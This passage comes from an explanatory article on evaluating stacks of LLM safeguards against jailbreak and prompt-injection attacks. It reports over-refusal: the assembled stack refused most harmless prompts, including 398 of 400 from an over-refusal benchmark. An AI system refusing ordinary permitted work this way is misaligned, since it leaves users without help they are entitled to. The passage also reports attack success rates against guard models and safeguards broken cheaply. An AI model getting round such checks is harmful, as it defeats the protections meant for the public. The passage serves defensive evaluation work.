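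| Six, protecting Llama-2 | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

The difference in the top row could easily be chance, but the estimates in the other two rows are clearly too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards on Vicuna. The estimates for these pairs were 6.7 to 8.7 percentage points too low, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to safeguards that interact. For pairs, the randomness of the attacks could produce a gap of the same size without any interaction. Two runs against the undefended model each succeed on about 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, so the share of requests on which both succeed is

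0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 66.7%

This is about 7 points below the success rate of a single run, although there is nothing to get past. The estimate from separate attacks counts a request only if every attack succeeded, so it treats a run that fails by chance as evidence of protection. Each additional safeguard adds another run that can fail this way. The method would therefore overestimate protection even for safeguards that never affect one another.

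The assembled stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts instead of the estimated 60, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Unlucky attacks can't explain the difference, because the test included no attacks. The likely cause is that the instruction to refuse and the vote over altered copies both change how the model answers, and together they produce refusals that neither produces separately. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

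Overlap between the safeguards' refusals should have lowered the stack's refusal rate. If the safeguards had refused independently at their measured rates, the stack would have refused 81%, compared with the 60% estimated from their actual overlap. The assembled stack showed none of this reduction. The false-alarm identity still holds for filters that only flag or pass, but two of these safeguards do something else.

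### The same guard model under another attack

The guard model was by far the best safeguard against the main attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a different kind of attack with about a thirtieth of the search budget.

| | Main attack | Low-budget attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on undefended Vicuna | 74% | 22% |
| Success with the guard model | 3% | 19% |

The low-budget attack was about six times as successful as the main attack against the guard model, but less successful against each of the other six safeguards, as expected from its smaller budget. Over the three rounds, 55 attempts got past the guard model only in the low-budget attack, and 6 only in the main attack.

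The rates with and without the guard model come from separate searches, so their ratio is only a rough measure of protection. Still, the guard model appears to have stopped nearly everything in one case and fairly little in the other. An operator who had seen only the main attack would have used a miss rate of 3% in the covariance identity, and any resulting estimate for a stack would also have been wrong. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a diversity figure means little unless it is reported with the stack, the attack and the protected model that produced it.

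The problem also affects defences against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the defences with the best results on a fixed benchmark let through up to 50.0% of attacks once attackers adapted to them.

### Filters that almost never fail

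φ is undefined for a filter that never fails in a test, just as it was for the filter that never flagged anything. With a few failures, it is defined but hard to interpret. Suppose one filter fails on 3 of 100 requests and another on 74. If the weaker filter also fails on all three, φ is 0.10, the highest value these failure rates allow. If it fails on only two of them, φ is −0.03. One request therefore moves the pair from complete overlap to an apparently negative correlation, and both values look close to independence.

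This occurred in the attacks on separate safeguards. The guard model and the improbable-text filter had a φ of 0.110, far below the baseline of 0.620. But the maximum possible φ for their respective failure rates of 3% and 72% is also about 0.11, so practically every request that got past the guard model also got past the filter. The low correlation therefore does not mean that the filter made up for the guard model's failures. Such correlations are also unstable. On Llama-2, where the guard model failed on about 1% of requests, the correlations between repeated attacks on it were −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704.

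Correlation is therefore more informative about weak filters than about the effective ones an operator would want to rely on. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe measuring the diversity of effective safeguards as an open problem. A tester can still count joint misses on a fixed test set, but the set must be large if joint misses are rare.

When attackers adapt, evaluators often measure the attackers' effort instead. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, call this "adversary effort" and treat it as the security counterpart of the time until a machine fails. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed 40 times as long to get past the newer model's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system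 it tested.

The research organisation FAR.AI measures attackers' effort in money. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in its tests, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. A measure of effort can also account for safeguards that have no miss rate, such as account bans. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) adds time to the testers' total whenever the developer would have banned them. None of these figures measures how much a particular filter contributes. Evaluators would have to repeat the attack without that filter to find out.

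### Where fixed test sets still work

Much misuse does not involve a patient search for inputs that every filter misses. Littlewood and Strigini describe a range from vandalism by large crowds, which produces enough data for forecasts, to one-off attacks by hostile governments, for which statistical extrapolation is nearly impossible. When misuse resembles crowd vandalism, an operator can build a test set from recent harmful traffic and expect the joint miss rate to stay roughly the same until users' behaviour or the filters change.

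Fixed sets can also help an operator choose between designs. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a probabilistic model can show one design to be better than another over a wide range of assumptions, even if nobody knows the exact probabilities. In a simple version of this argument for filters, if one stack has a lower joint miss rate than another on every type of attack, it also has a lower rate on any mix of those types, so the operator doesn't need to know which mix to expect. Yang's comparison does not meet this condition, because stacks with fixed rules clearly beat pairs of language models on one set of actions but not on the external set.

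A stack that is better on every known type of attack can still lose its advantage when attackers find new types, as the guard model's results suggest. A fixed test set is therefore a reasonable way to reject designs that add nothing against ordinary inputs before spending money on adaptive attacks against the rest.

The two kinds of test also measure different parts of the overall joint miss rate. Suppose 99% of harmful inputs are ordinary and the stack misses 1% of those, while the remaining 1% come from attackers who adapt and get half of their inputs through. The joint miss rate is then 0.99% + 0.50% = 1.49%, and the adaptive attackers account for about a third of it. If they are also the attackers most able to cause serious harm, their share of the risk is larger still, and a test on ordinary inputs would leave most of the risk unmeasured.
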